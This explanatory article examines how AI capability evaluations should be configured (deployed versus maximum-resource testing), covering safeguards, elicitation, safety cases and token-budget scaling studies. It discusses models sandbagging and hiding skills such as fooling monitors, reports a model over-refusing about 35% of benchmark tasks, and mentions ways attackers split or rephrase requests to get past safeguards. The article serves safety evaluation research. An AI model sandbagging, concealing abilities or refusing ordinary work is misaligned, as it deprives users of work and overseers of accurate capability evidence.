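# Should AI capability evaluations test models as deployed or with maximum resources?

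## What makes up the configuration that an evaluation tests?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations before a model's release. They mostly want to know whether the model could help someone break into computer systems or build a biological weapon, and whether it could carry out AI research by itself. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how the results inform decisions about safeguards and further development.

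An evaluation's result depends on the model, the task, and the configuration, which consists of how much computation the model may use, which tools it gets, how many attempts count, and whether its safeguards are on. Evaluators can test the model exactly as customers get it, or give it everything that a determined attacker or the developer itself could add.

### From a test score to a decision

Testers start from a threat model, a description of who could cause which harm, by what path and with what resources. If biologists believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops most amateurs from making a pathogen, testers check whether the AI model can supply that skill, for example by finding the mistake in a failed experiment.

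A developer also needs to decide in advance what a high score would change. Developers usually do this by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they say they will add protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. California law now requires large developers to publish how they define theirs. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical.

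When a model crosses a threshold, the developer usually adds protections and may still release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company judged its new model to have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI encrypted the stored copies of the model, monitored all tool-using work with it, paused internal projects that did not comply, and strengthened the safeguards on the public version before putting it on sale. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a similar decision from November, when OpenAI judged a successor to be High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level.

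In its September verdict, OpenAI said Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so even the verdict describes a model plus a configuration.

### The parts of a configuration

The first choice is which variant of the model to test. The released version is trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers often also keep a helpful-only variant that does not refuse, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Anthropic ran the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 on a test of running online influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The helpful-only variant isn't always stronger. When OpenAI tested how well Astra could predict the effects of mutations on a human protein's function, the ordinary model scored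 0.40 and a helpful-only model scored 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and OpenAI reported the higher score.

Trained refusals are part of the model, while filters and account controls sit around it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a model's results can depend on which of these safeguards are active. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested several configurations of one underlying model on evading the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. With every biological safeguard removed, the model scored 69.8%. With only the outer filters off, an early version refused just 2.1% of the requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, and the full production safeguards also blocked every request.

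A model's score also depends on how evaluators count refusals. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge behind biological weapons and used an expert baseline of 80% as the threshold. Astra scored 63.33%, but the score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every full or partial refusal as a correct answer. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 errors. SecureBio excludes refused questions when it scores its knowledge tests, which here would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. Astra is therefore below the threshold only when refusals count as wrong answers.

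Safeguards can even change which model answers the test questions. Score rankings like those in *The Batch* depend on one model having produced each answer, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could not assume this.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on one benchmark of long professional work. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through, so both models contributed to some of the final answers.

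Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reference page for programmers, lists five levels for the model, from low to max. Raising the setting doesn't improve scores on every test. On ExploitBench, which asks for working attacks on known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, Astra scored 100% at the lowest effort OpenAI tried, though OpenAI suspects the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities in training inflated the result.

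A token budget caps the text that a model may read and write in one attempt. Tokens are the small units of text, often fragments of words, that models process and companies bill for. Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens, so an attempt that may write ten million tokens can cost $500. A time limit similarly caps how long an attempt may run. When OpenAI's staff set Astra to attack a hardened web browser, the first working attack came after 29 hours, so a test with a 24-hour limit would have recorded a failure. That attack worked against a build that lacked some of the public version's protections, and adapting it to the official release took another 12 hours.

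A language model by itself turns text into more text. The scaffold is the software around it that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares several scaffolds, starting with a simple question and answer. Another runs the model through up to five rounds of thought, action and observation. A third splits the question into parts, gives each part to a separate call of the model, and uses a final call to assemble the answer. METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities with the best scaffold available, which should at least include a command line, room to reason step by step, and a way to manage tasks too long for the model's working memory. OpenAI's browser test went well past that minimum, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are further instances of the model working on parts of the task.

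The configuration also includes the number of attempts. The security firm Irregular gave Astra ten long attack scenarios. The model solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%, so the result depends on whether testers count any success or average over attempts. Testers often write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Repeated attempts help more when the model learns something from each. In one OpenAI test of machine-learning skill, the model may submit up to three solutions, see how each scores on the hidden test data, and improve its work. Anything that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in this way is a verifier. Someone writing an exploit can check it by running it, but someone following a laboratory protocol has to do the experiment to find out whether it worked.

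The last part is fine-tuning, in which someone continues a model's training on chosen examples. METR treats an ethical refusal as a "spurious" failure because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove it. However, OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for Astra, so an ordinary customer can't do this, though someone who stole a copy of the model could.

### The two ends of the range

The deployed configuration is the model with the settings, tools, limits and safeguards that its users get. The maximum-resource configuration is the model with the most computation, best scaffold, most attempts and fewest restrictions that the tester can arrange. Many tests fall between the two, because testers can set each part separately. For example, a tester may switch off the filters but allow only one short attempt.

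The upper end is not fixed. It depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and a tester with a better scaffold or more money may always get further. If that work falls short, the model scores below what it could do, which is called under-elicitation. OpenAI therefore calls its results for Astra "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

### Which deployed configuration?

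Even at the lower end, where an evaluator could simply buy the product, there may be several products to choose from. According to its price list for business customers in autumn 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra as "GPT-6 Pro" in its chat service, under its own name in the coding agent Codex, inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and in a special configuration for lawyers that required approval. Programmers could also access the model directly and build their own scaffold around it.

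These versions of the deployed model differ in the parts that a tester has to choose. Notebookcheck reported a limit of 50 Astra messages a week in the chat window for subscribers paying $100 a month, and 200 for those paying $200. A programmer on the lowest paid tier could process 500,000 tokens a minute, while one on the highest tier could process 40 million.

Some companies also sell a more expensive mode that does some of the work an evaluator would otherwise do to draw out a model's capabilities. Google offered Gemini 3 Pro with an optional mode, Gemini 3 Deep Think, that explored several hypotheses in parallel before answering. OpenAI says its "ultra" setting coordinates multiple agents across parallel streams of work. A test of the same model in its standard mode would miss capabilities that a paying customer can get by selecting a different mode.

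Safeguards also vary between customers. Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Behavior may also depend on how the general public accesses a model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where standing safety instructions precede every conversation, than through the programming interface without those instructions. Testing a model "as deployed" therefore requires specifying the product, price tier and type of customer.

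### One model, eight results

An example with invented scores shows how much these choices can matter. A test has 100 hacking tasks, and a developer has promised extra protections for any model that solves at least 50. The tester chooses between the released and helpful-only variants, between a budget of one million and ten million output tokens per attempt, and between one attempt and the best of five. The released variant always refuses a fifth of the tasks it could otherwise solve.

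| Budget and attempts | Released variant | Helpful-only variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens, one attempt | 32 | 40 |
| 1 million tokens, best of five | 44 | 55 |
| 10 million tokens, one attempt | 48 | 60 |
| 10 million tokens, best of five | 60 | 75 |

Four of the eight results reach the threshold, namely all those with two or more generous choices. A tester who removed the refusals but kept the small budget and single attempt would report 40 and might reasonably believe the test was tough. The released variant, with all its refusals intact, reaches 60 when given the larger budget and five attempts.

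At Astra's output price, running all 100 tasks costs at most $5,000 in the cheapest row and $250,000 in the most expensive. The larger sum is a real burden for a tester, but an attacker may care about only one target, and five long attempts at it cost at most $2,500.

### Whose resources should the test assume?

When evaluators choose a configuration, they are in practice choosing whose resources to assume. An amateur with a chat subscription faces the developer's safeguards and a weekly message limit. A criminal group can pay for API access, write a scaffold and try many times. A state that steals the model faces none of the developer's filters and can retrain it. An employee of the developer may already have a version that does not refuse requests.

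OpenAI's published rule, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is that testing should approximate the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract", with adjustments for expected access, such as fine-tuning when the company plans to release the model's weights. METR also supports testing for full capability because, even when nobody can steal or retrain a model, the many users of a widely available one will together try far more prompts and tools than any test team.

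Tying the configuration to an adversary is sensible, but evaluators still have to estimate the adversary's money, skill and patience for the threat model, which is difficult. For the invented model above, the released variant is below the threshold if the adversary will spend $50 on a target, and above it if the adversary will spend $2,500.

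## What can each kind of test prove?

Completing a task in a test shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model couldn't do it with the tokens, tools and instructions it had. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to check whether a tester has drawn out everything the model can do.

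In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Security researchers at Google then put the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The original score was accurate for the poor setup used in that test, but it understated what the model could do.

Strictly speaking, even a lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but that score doesn't establish what the model can do on a company's network.

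The same asymmetry holds in both configurations, though the results mean different things:

| | The model succeeds | The model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed configuration | Customers can get this help now | This product, with these settings, did not give the help |
| Maximum-resource configuration | The ability exists, though customers may be unable to reach it | The tester's best effort did not bring the ability out |

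### How much is a failure worth?

Some of the doubt after a failed test is sampling error, which more trials reduce. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model produces nothing harmful in 520 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful output is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. At a rate of 0.57%, though, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little statistical power for the thresholds in their own policy claims.

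More trials don't fix a bad setup, however. Ten thousand more runs of the original GPT-4 Turbo test would only have made the 5% estimate more precise. As Kaur points out, the measured rate depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how testers drew their samples.

Testers can check the procedure by running it on a positive control, a model they already know has the ability. Suppose a red team, a group playing the attacker, succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but according to Kaur almost none publish how often their procedure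 works on them.

### The argument that a model is safe because it is unable

Developers often want to argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious damage. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines inability as the system being "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A test with the safeguards on can't establish inability. It supports a different argument, which the paper calls control, that the existing safeguards prevent serious damage whatever the model could do without them.

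An inability argument needs an upper bound. If a model solves 40 tasks and the danger line is 50, the developer still has to show that no realistic setup would have got it to 50. The template by Goemans and colleagues sets out how a developer could try to show this for cyberattacks. It takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim, which engineers also use for nuclear plants and aircraft. Slightly condensed, the steps are:

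1. The developer states the objective, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed.
2. It divides attacks into conventional ones, which testers can list, and novel ones, which they can't. For novel attacks it relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.
3. For conventional attacks it writes risk models, each with an actor, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The developer tests the easiest risk models first, because a model that can't help there probably can't help with harder ones.
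4. It chooses proxy tasks, here "capture the flag" exercises in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden string. It sets the pass mark by how well people of different skill levels do without the model.
5. It decides how to run the tests: the model alone, the model with some human oversight, or volunteers working with the model's help.
6. It runs the tests and reports scores below the pass mark.
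7. It argues that the scores are not misleadingly low, because the testers tried hard enough and the model did not underperform on purpose.

Step 7 depends mostly on elicitation. Even if every earlier step is correct, the conclusion is false if a better scaffold would have raised the scores above the pass mark. Elicitation also matters in step 5, because a criminal who can program may build an agent around the model that does better than a volunteer typing questions into a chat window.

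How hard the testers must try depends on the risk model. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation where the actor is unsophisticated. At the most demanding standard, testers add tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and keep revising them until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain. Goemans and colleagues note that this could go wrong if people who discover better techniques keep them secret, or if a state has a private database of vulnerabilities to train on. They suggest conservative thresholds as a partial remedy. They also assume, without evidence, that insufficient effort and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons for a falsely low score.

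The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff co-wrote the template, calls it a proof of concept that covers only some of the arguments a full safety case would need.

A maximum-resource test alone can't prove that a model lacks a capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) lists four assumptions behind any such argument from tests: the developer has thought of every relevant capability, has tasks that cover them all, has tasks realistic enough to predict behavior in deployment, and either has elicited performance close to the model's ceiling or knows how to extrapolate to it. More resources help only with the last assumption, so a tester with an unlimited token budget can still miss an attack route that nobody thought to test.

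Developers can make up for some of this with a safety margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of a model too weak to be likely to cause a catastrophe. It adds that developers need a large margin because later scaffolds may make a model more dangerous. The margin has to be as big as the possible gain from better elicitation. In the invented hacking test above, the helpful-only variant solved 40 tasks in the cheapest setup and 75 in the one with the most resources. A developer who could afford only the cheapest setup would have had to know about this 35-task gap beforehand and lower the alarm threshold from 50 tasks to 15.

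These margins disappear as models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, some weeks before it judged that Astra had them. The announcement was enough to end the inability argument, which fails once the developer loses confidence in the upper bound on capabilities, even if nobody has demonstrated the danger.

Anthropic still makes an inability argument about automated AI research. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1, it rated this risk as low because the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", and said that METR's external tests were consistent with this. Its evidence for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was thinner. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. Opus 4.6 had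 reached the top of most of the autonomy tests, so they could not set an upper bound on its abilities and, as METR noted, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

### What people could draw out, and what the model might do by itself

An upper bound may have to cover human attackers or the model's own behavior, and these need different evidence. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a person could get out of the model by fine-tuning it or building scaffolds around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model might do if something in deployment triggers dangerous behavior that testers had not seen.

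For human attackers, the main question is whether the testers can match their labor and skill. The essay describes a hypothetical red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists it stands in for. The red team can also read about any improved scaffold that somebody publishes. But no team can stand in for the whole open-source research community, so Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests as methods improve. The developer can then respond, as long as the software stays secure on its own servers.

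A larger red team may not help evaluators assess what a model might do on its own. Barnett and Thiergart note that when evaluators test for misuse, they can ignore any ability that no human can bring out. But a misaligned model acting by itself might use abilities that every human tester missed. It might also sandbag, deliberately performing below its ability to appear safe.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that a model that can tell apart every pair of inputs a weaker model can tell apart is able, in principle, to give exactly the weaker model's answers. A strong chess player can likewise copy a weak player's moves. If the stronger model does this, no evaluator who sees only the answers can distinguish the two, no matter how hard the tasks are or how elaborate the scaffold is. The proof establishes that a perfect imitation exists, not that a real model could find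 it. An imperfect imitation may leave traces, and evidence that the model doesn't control may also reveal the hidden ability. But anyone who concludes from behavior alone that a model can't do something has to assume that it cooperated, even in a maximum-resource test.

Redwood Research describes three kinds of evidence for that assumption: the model may be unable to think of a sandbagging strategy, its scores may continue the trend of earlier models, or it may do well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones, as models usually do. Sandbagging is also risky for the model, since underperforming on a few tasks looks odd and underperforming on many gives engineers more chances to train the habit away. But testers don't know what a normal score looks like for some unusual skills, such as fooling a monitor that reads the model's internal activity, so a model could hide those skills fairly safely.

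Developers can also fine-tune a model on correct solutions to some tasks and test it on the rest. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one correct demonstration was enough to restore the full performance of models that researchers had built to sandbag, although the training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. Redwood Research worries that if a developer has only ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, a model could sandbag on one important task among the other five. Human demonstrations also can't teach a model to use abilities that people lack.

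How much this matters today is unclear. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models sometimes sandbagged when prompted to, but that there was no evidence of spontaneous attempts as of January 2026.

### The case for testing the deployed configuration

A member of the public who wants help with an attack faces the refusals, filters and account controls together, and only a test with all of them on can show whether the combination works. This evidence has become more important as companies have moved from arguing that their models lack dangerous capabilities to relying on safeguards. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* documents this change and criticizes Google DeepMind's report for including almost no information about the safeguards the company relies on.

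Anthropic's paired releases, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, show how far the results can diverge. On cyber tasks, Fable 5 performs only about as well as Opus 4.8, the older model that handles its flagged requests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. Testing Mythos 5 would therefore overstate the cyber capability that the general public gained from the release.

When a deployed model refuses requests in a standard benchmark, this shows only that its safeguards stop people who make plain requests. To test the safeguards against attackers, a tester can keep the deployed configuration fixed and rephrase requests, split them into innocent-looking parts or try several accounts. The tester also needs to know which model replied. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search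 the logs to separate the two models' work.

Deployed tests can also come closer to real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the users' questions. A developer can't infer anything about deployment from zero harmful answers on such a set unless it has some reason to think that results on the set correlate with the model's behavior in deployment. However, Kaur's comparison covers ordinary users, and the worry is about attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so nobody can say how well the test prompts represent it.

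Cost is a good reason to favor short attempts. At Astra's price, $250,000 buys 500 long attempts of ten million output tokens each, or 5,000 short ones of a million. If every attempt fails, and the attempts are independent, the tester can bound the success rate at about 0.6% for long attempts or 0.06% for short ones. The short attempts give a tighter bound and leave money for more kinds of task. But that bound applies only to what the model does with a million tokens, so it doesn't help if the attacker will use ten million.

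The last argument is that maximum-resource tests raise alarms over attacks that nobody will pay for. Barnett and Thiergart partly agree, noting that if a model doesn't significantly exceed human abilities, a sophisticated group may find it easier to carry out an attack itself than to spend heavily on getting the model to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether current tests overestimate or underestimate the risk in chemistry and biology. False alarms are therefore a real possibility, and they lead to delayed or restricted products.

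Releasing an unsafe model and needlessly delaying a safe one are rarely equally harmful. According to Kaur, a regulator who considers the first a hundred times worse, and who starts from even odds that the model is safe, should want evidence that favors safety by a hundred to one. Once a model offers a new ability, or automates an attack cheaply enough to repeat it at scale, even a skilled group has a reason to invest in eliciting that capability.

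### The case for testing with maximum resources

Attackers may use a scaffold that the developer never tried. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that scaffolds often cost little compared with training a model, that groups with few resources have already built effective ones, and that the method for building one spreads freely once people know it. It cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool in autumn 2025. A test with the developer's standard tools would not have covered that scaffold.

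Goemans, Altman and colleagues themselves call the absolute ceiling "increasingly elusive", and report that developers now more often ask what an actor could elicit from a model with a given amount of resources and time. This makes the test finite and partly answers the complaint about false alarms. But the test still depends on a guess about the actor, and Goemans, Altman and colleagues doubt that a developer can foresee everything later users will manage to do.

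Falling costs make the guess harder. If the price of tokens halved every year, five long attempts on one target, which cost up to $2,500 now, would cost about $310 in three years. A hobbyist could then afford a setup that only a company can afford today. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, this is a reason to test again next year, since the developer can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model.

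That remedy is unavailable once a developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can copy them and the developer can't recall the copies. The cyber template therefore calls for more foresight in a safety case for an open model. Redwood Research thinks a developer probably can't build a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". A maximum-resource test before release is still the closest available approximation, but for an open model even a very good one should come with a wide margin.

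Stolen weights raise a similar problem. A thief escapes the filters and can fine-tune away the refusals, so a test with the safeguards on can't show what the thief would gain. Testing without them is useful even if no theft ever happens, because the developer has to decide how heavily to guard the weights before it knows whether anyone will steal them.

### What evaluators have that attackers lack

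Evaluators of a closed model have considerable advantages over an amateur. They can use the helpful-only variant and may be able to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. The amateur usually has neither option, must get past the safeguards, and probably knows less about AI and the attack. If a competent team with all these advantages can't make the model useful for an attack, an amateur probably won't either, at least with the methods available at the time.

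Barnett and Thiergart warn that this reasoning depends on the developer's security. If the weights leak, an attacker can fine-tune them too, and has essentially the same access to the model as the evaluator. They cite expert opinion from 2024 that determined states could steal the weights of leading models.

Attackers differ greatly in capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which argues for fitting evaluations to the actors that developers worry about, describes a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions, and takes account of staff, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. A red team that is much more capable than first-level attackers may still be much less capable than those at the fifth level.

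States may also have resources that evaluators can't buy. Goemans, Altman and colleagues mention undisclosed software vulnerabilities, data on non-public pathogens and government-only ranges for practicing cyberattacks. They point to research in which specialized data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. Because states keep their abilities secret, evaluators can't easily estimate how far they lag behind states.

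Developers can ask their own government's security agencies for help, and some already work with them. This may close part of the gap, but agencies and their rivals hold different assets. An agency that tests a model with its own secret data learns what its own side could do with the model, but still has to guess what a rival's data would add.

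## How much do larger token budgets raise measured capability?

A developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous has to know how much better it would do with a larger token budget. The budget is the easiest part of the configuration to vary, because a tester only has to change one number and pay for the extra tokens. In tests that AISI published in 2026, larger budgets raised scores a lot in hacking and mathematics but hardly at all in medicine. In software engineering, the gain depends heavily on which budget is used as the baseline.

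The most systematic evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI researchers. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training, and testers usually count it in tokens.

### AISI's experiment

The main experiment used six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and five public benchmarks:

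- TerminalBench sets jobs at a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro sets repairs to real software.
- FrontierMath sets expert-level mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam asks expert questions from many fields.
- HealthBench sets medical conversations, which a second model grades against physicians' checklists.

The researchers added earlier AISI data from two cyber tests: a suite of 71 capture-the-flag exercises and a simulated network attack called The Last Ones. That brought the total to 12 models, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took all seven tests.

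On the public benchmarks, each model tried each task ten times, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without. The budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, except for the capture-the-flag exercises (50 million) and The Last Ones (up to 100 million). McFadyen and colleagues describe their budgets on the public benchmarks as one to three orders of magnitude larger than usual.

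No model in the study could fit 10 million tokens in its context window. The smallest window was about 200,000 tokens, so the scaffold used context compaction. When the running record passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized its earlier work and continued from the summary. A summary can omit a detail that matters later, but without compaction a run would have ended long before it reached 10 million tokens.

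The models could submit answers repeatedly, and every benchmark in the main experiment used the same general scaffold. The researchers deliberately kept the method simple, so tuning the scaffold to each benchmark could probably raise scores.

### From one long run to a whole curve

Testing every budget separately would be expensive. McFadyen and colleagues instead ran each attempt to the largest budget and noted when the success came. For run *i*, let *s* be the final score (1 for a solved task, 0 for an unsolved one) and *κ* the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The run's score at any budget *t* is then:

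S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The average of S(t) over all runs is the cumulative success curve, a type of capability curve, which plots a model's score against the inference compute it was allowed. If 40 of 100 runs succeed within 5 million tokens and three more succeed between 5 and 10 million, the curve is at 40% for a budget of 5 million tokens and 43% for 10 million.

This curve cannot fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The method also assumes that a model works the same way under a tight token limit as under a loose one, but a model told it had only a million tokens might use fewer steps.

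To judge whether a curve has flattened, the researchers calculate its growth rate at the cap, the largest budget they tested:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain over the last doubling by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, converts it to a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. In the example, the last doubling added 3 points, so the growth rate is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if this rate is below 1 point, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

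That cutoff is very sensitive for a small benchmark. Each model had 120 runs across the 12 FrontierMath problems, so a single lucky late success adds 0.83 points and produces a growth rate of 2.8, which is enough to classify the curve as still rising.

The pattern on the larger benchmarks is more convincing. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and on the capture-the-flag exercises, all ten were still improving at 50 million. But on HealthBench, the scores of all six models had leveled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

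### Gains beyond the usual budget

The table gives the average gain that McFadyen and colleagues found when they raised each benchmark's token budget from its usual level to their own. Where published budgets cover a range, they took the upper end as the usual level. The last column converts their figures to a gain per tenfold increase in tokens, so that large and small budget increases can be compared.

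| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

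The two large gains are imprecise. McFadyen and colleagues report uncertainties of ±11.0 for FrontierMath and ±10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam. On a 12-problem test, 11.7 points amounts to less than one and a half problems.

The researchers raised TerminalBench's token budget by only 37%, so its small gain doesn't show that extra tokens have stopped helping. If the gain continued at the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, close to the gain on FrontierMath. Extrapolating from such a small increase is risky, though the estimate is consistent with all six curves still rising at the cap. SWE-Bench Pro scores barely improved even though the budget nearly doubled.

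Each HealthBench run had a budget of 10 million tokens, but the scaffold stopped a run once the model gave three equivalent answers in a row. At least 99.5% of runs ended this way, well before using the full budget. A scaffold that pushed models to try something different instead of repeating an answer might get more from the same budget.

### Why AISI also reports a gain of 25%

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary for general readers, reports a much larger gain for software, with performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro improving by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. That comparison has a different starting point from the one that found gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

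TerminalBench's official rules limit time, not tokens, and allow 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task. SWE-Bench Pro limits the number of turns. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into ranges of 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 473,000 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. They measured their small gains from the top of each range. The 25% gain is measured from 1 million tokens, so it includes the steep part of the curve below the top of the range.

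The lower starting point is probably closer to normal practice on TerminalBench, where the median time limit is 15 minutes. The budgets grew by "one to three orders of magnitude" only when measured from the lower ends of the starting ranges. Measured from the upper ends, the two software budgets less than doubled.

AISI doesn't specify whether the 25% gain is relative or in percentage points. Relative seems more likely, because the 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath, from a base of about 51%, is a relative gain of 23%, close to the 22% or so that AISI gives for mathematics and academic questions. If the software figure is also relative, it corresponds to about 13 percentage points.

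### Hacking tasks

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* had already reported the effect in cybersecurity in March 2026. AISI and Irregular each tested models on their own private tasks. Older models had usually stopped making progress early, because they lost track of their work or could not recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly added cost. Models released from November 2025 onward could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

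About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. That is far below the $500 that ten million tokens of Astra's output would cost, because these budgets also count the text a model reads, which is much cheaper. The expense for AISI comes from repeating such runs over many tasks.

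Success rates in these tests rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model might go from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, it would cross a developer's threshold of 40% at about 180 million tokens. Testers stop because each further gain of the same size takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

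Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again with a very large one because testers pay to continue runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI recommends looking for the budget between these extremes where cost per success is lowest. This method works well for finding the cheapest attack, but it can miss the model's maximum capability. In AISI's example, a success takes up to 40 million tokens at the small budget and up to 167 million at the large one. A tester who compared only these two budgets by cost would choose the small one and report a 5% success rate.

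### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

Capture-the-flag exercises are mostly short and self-contained, while AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model has to chain many steps together. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance through stolen passwords to copying data out of a protected database. AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

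AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The range has no active defenders, and the attacker starts with a foothold in the network, so a real company would be harder to attack.

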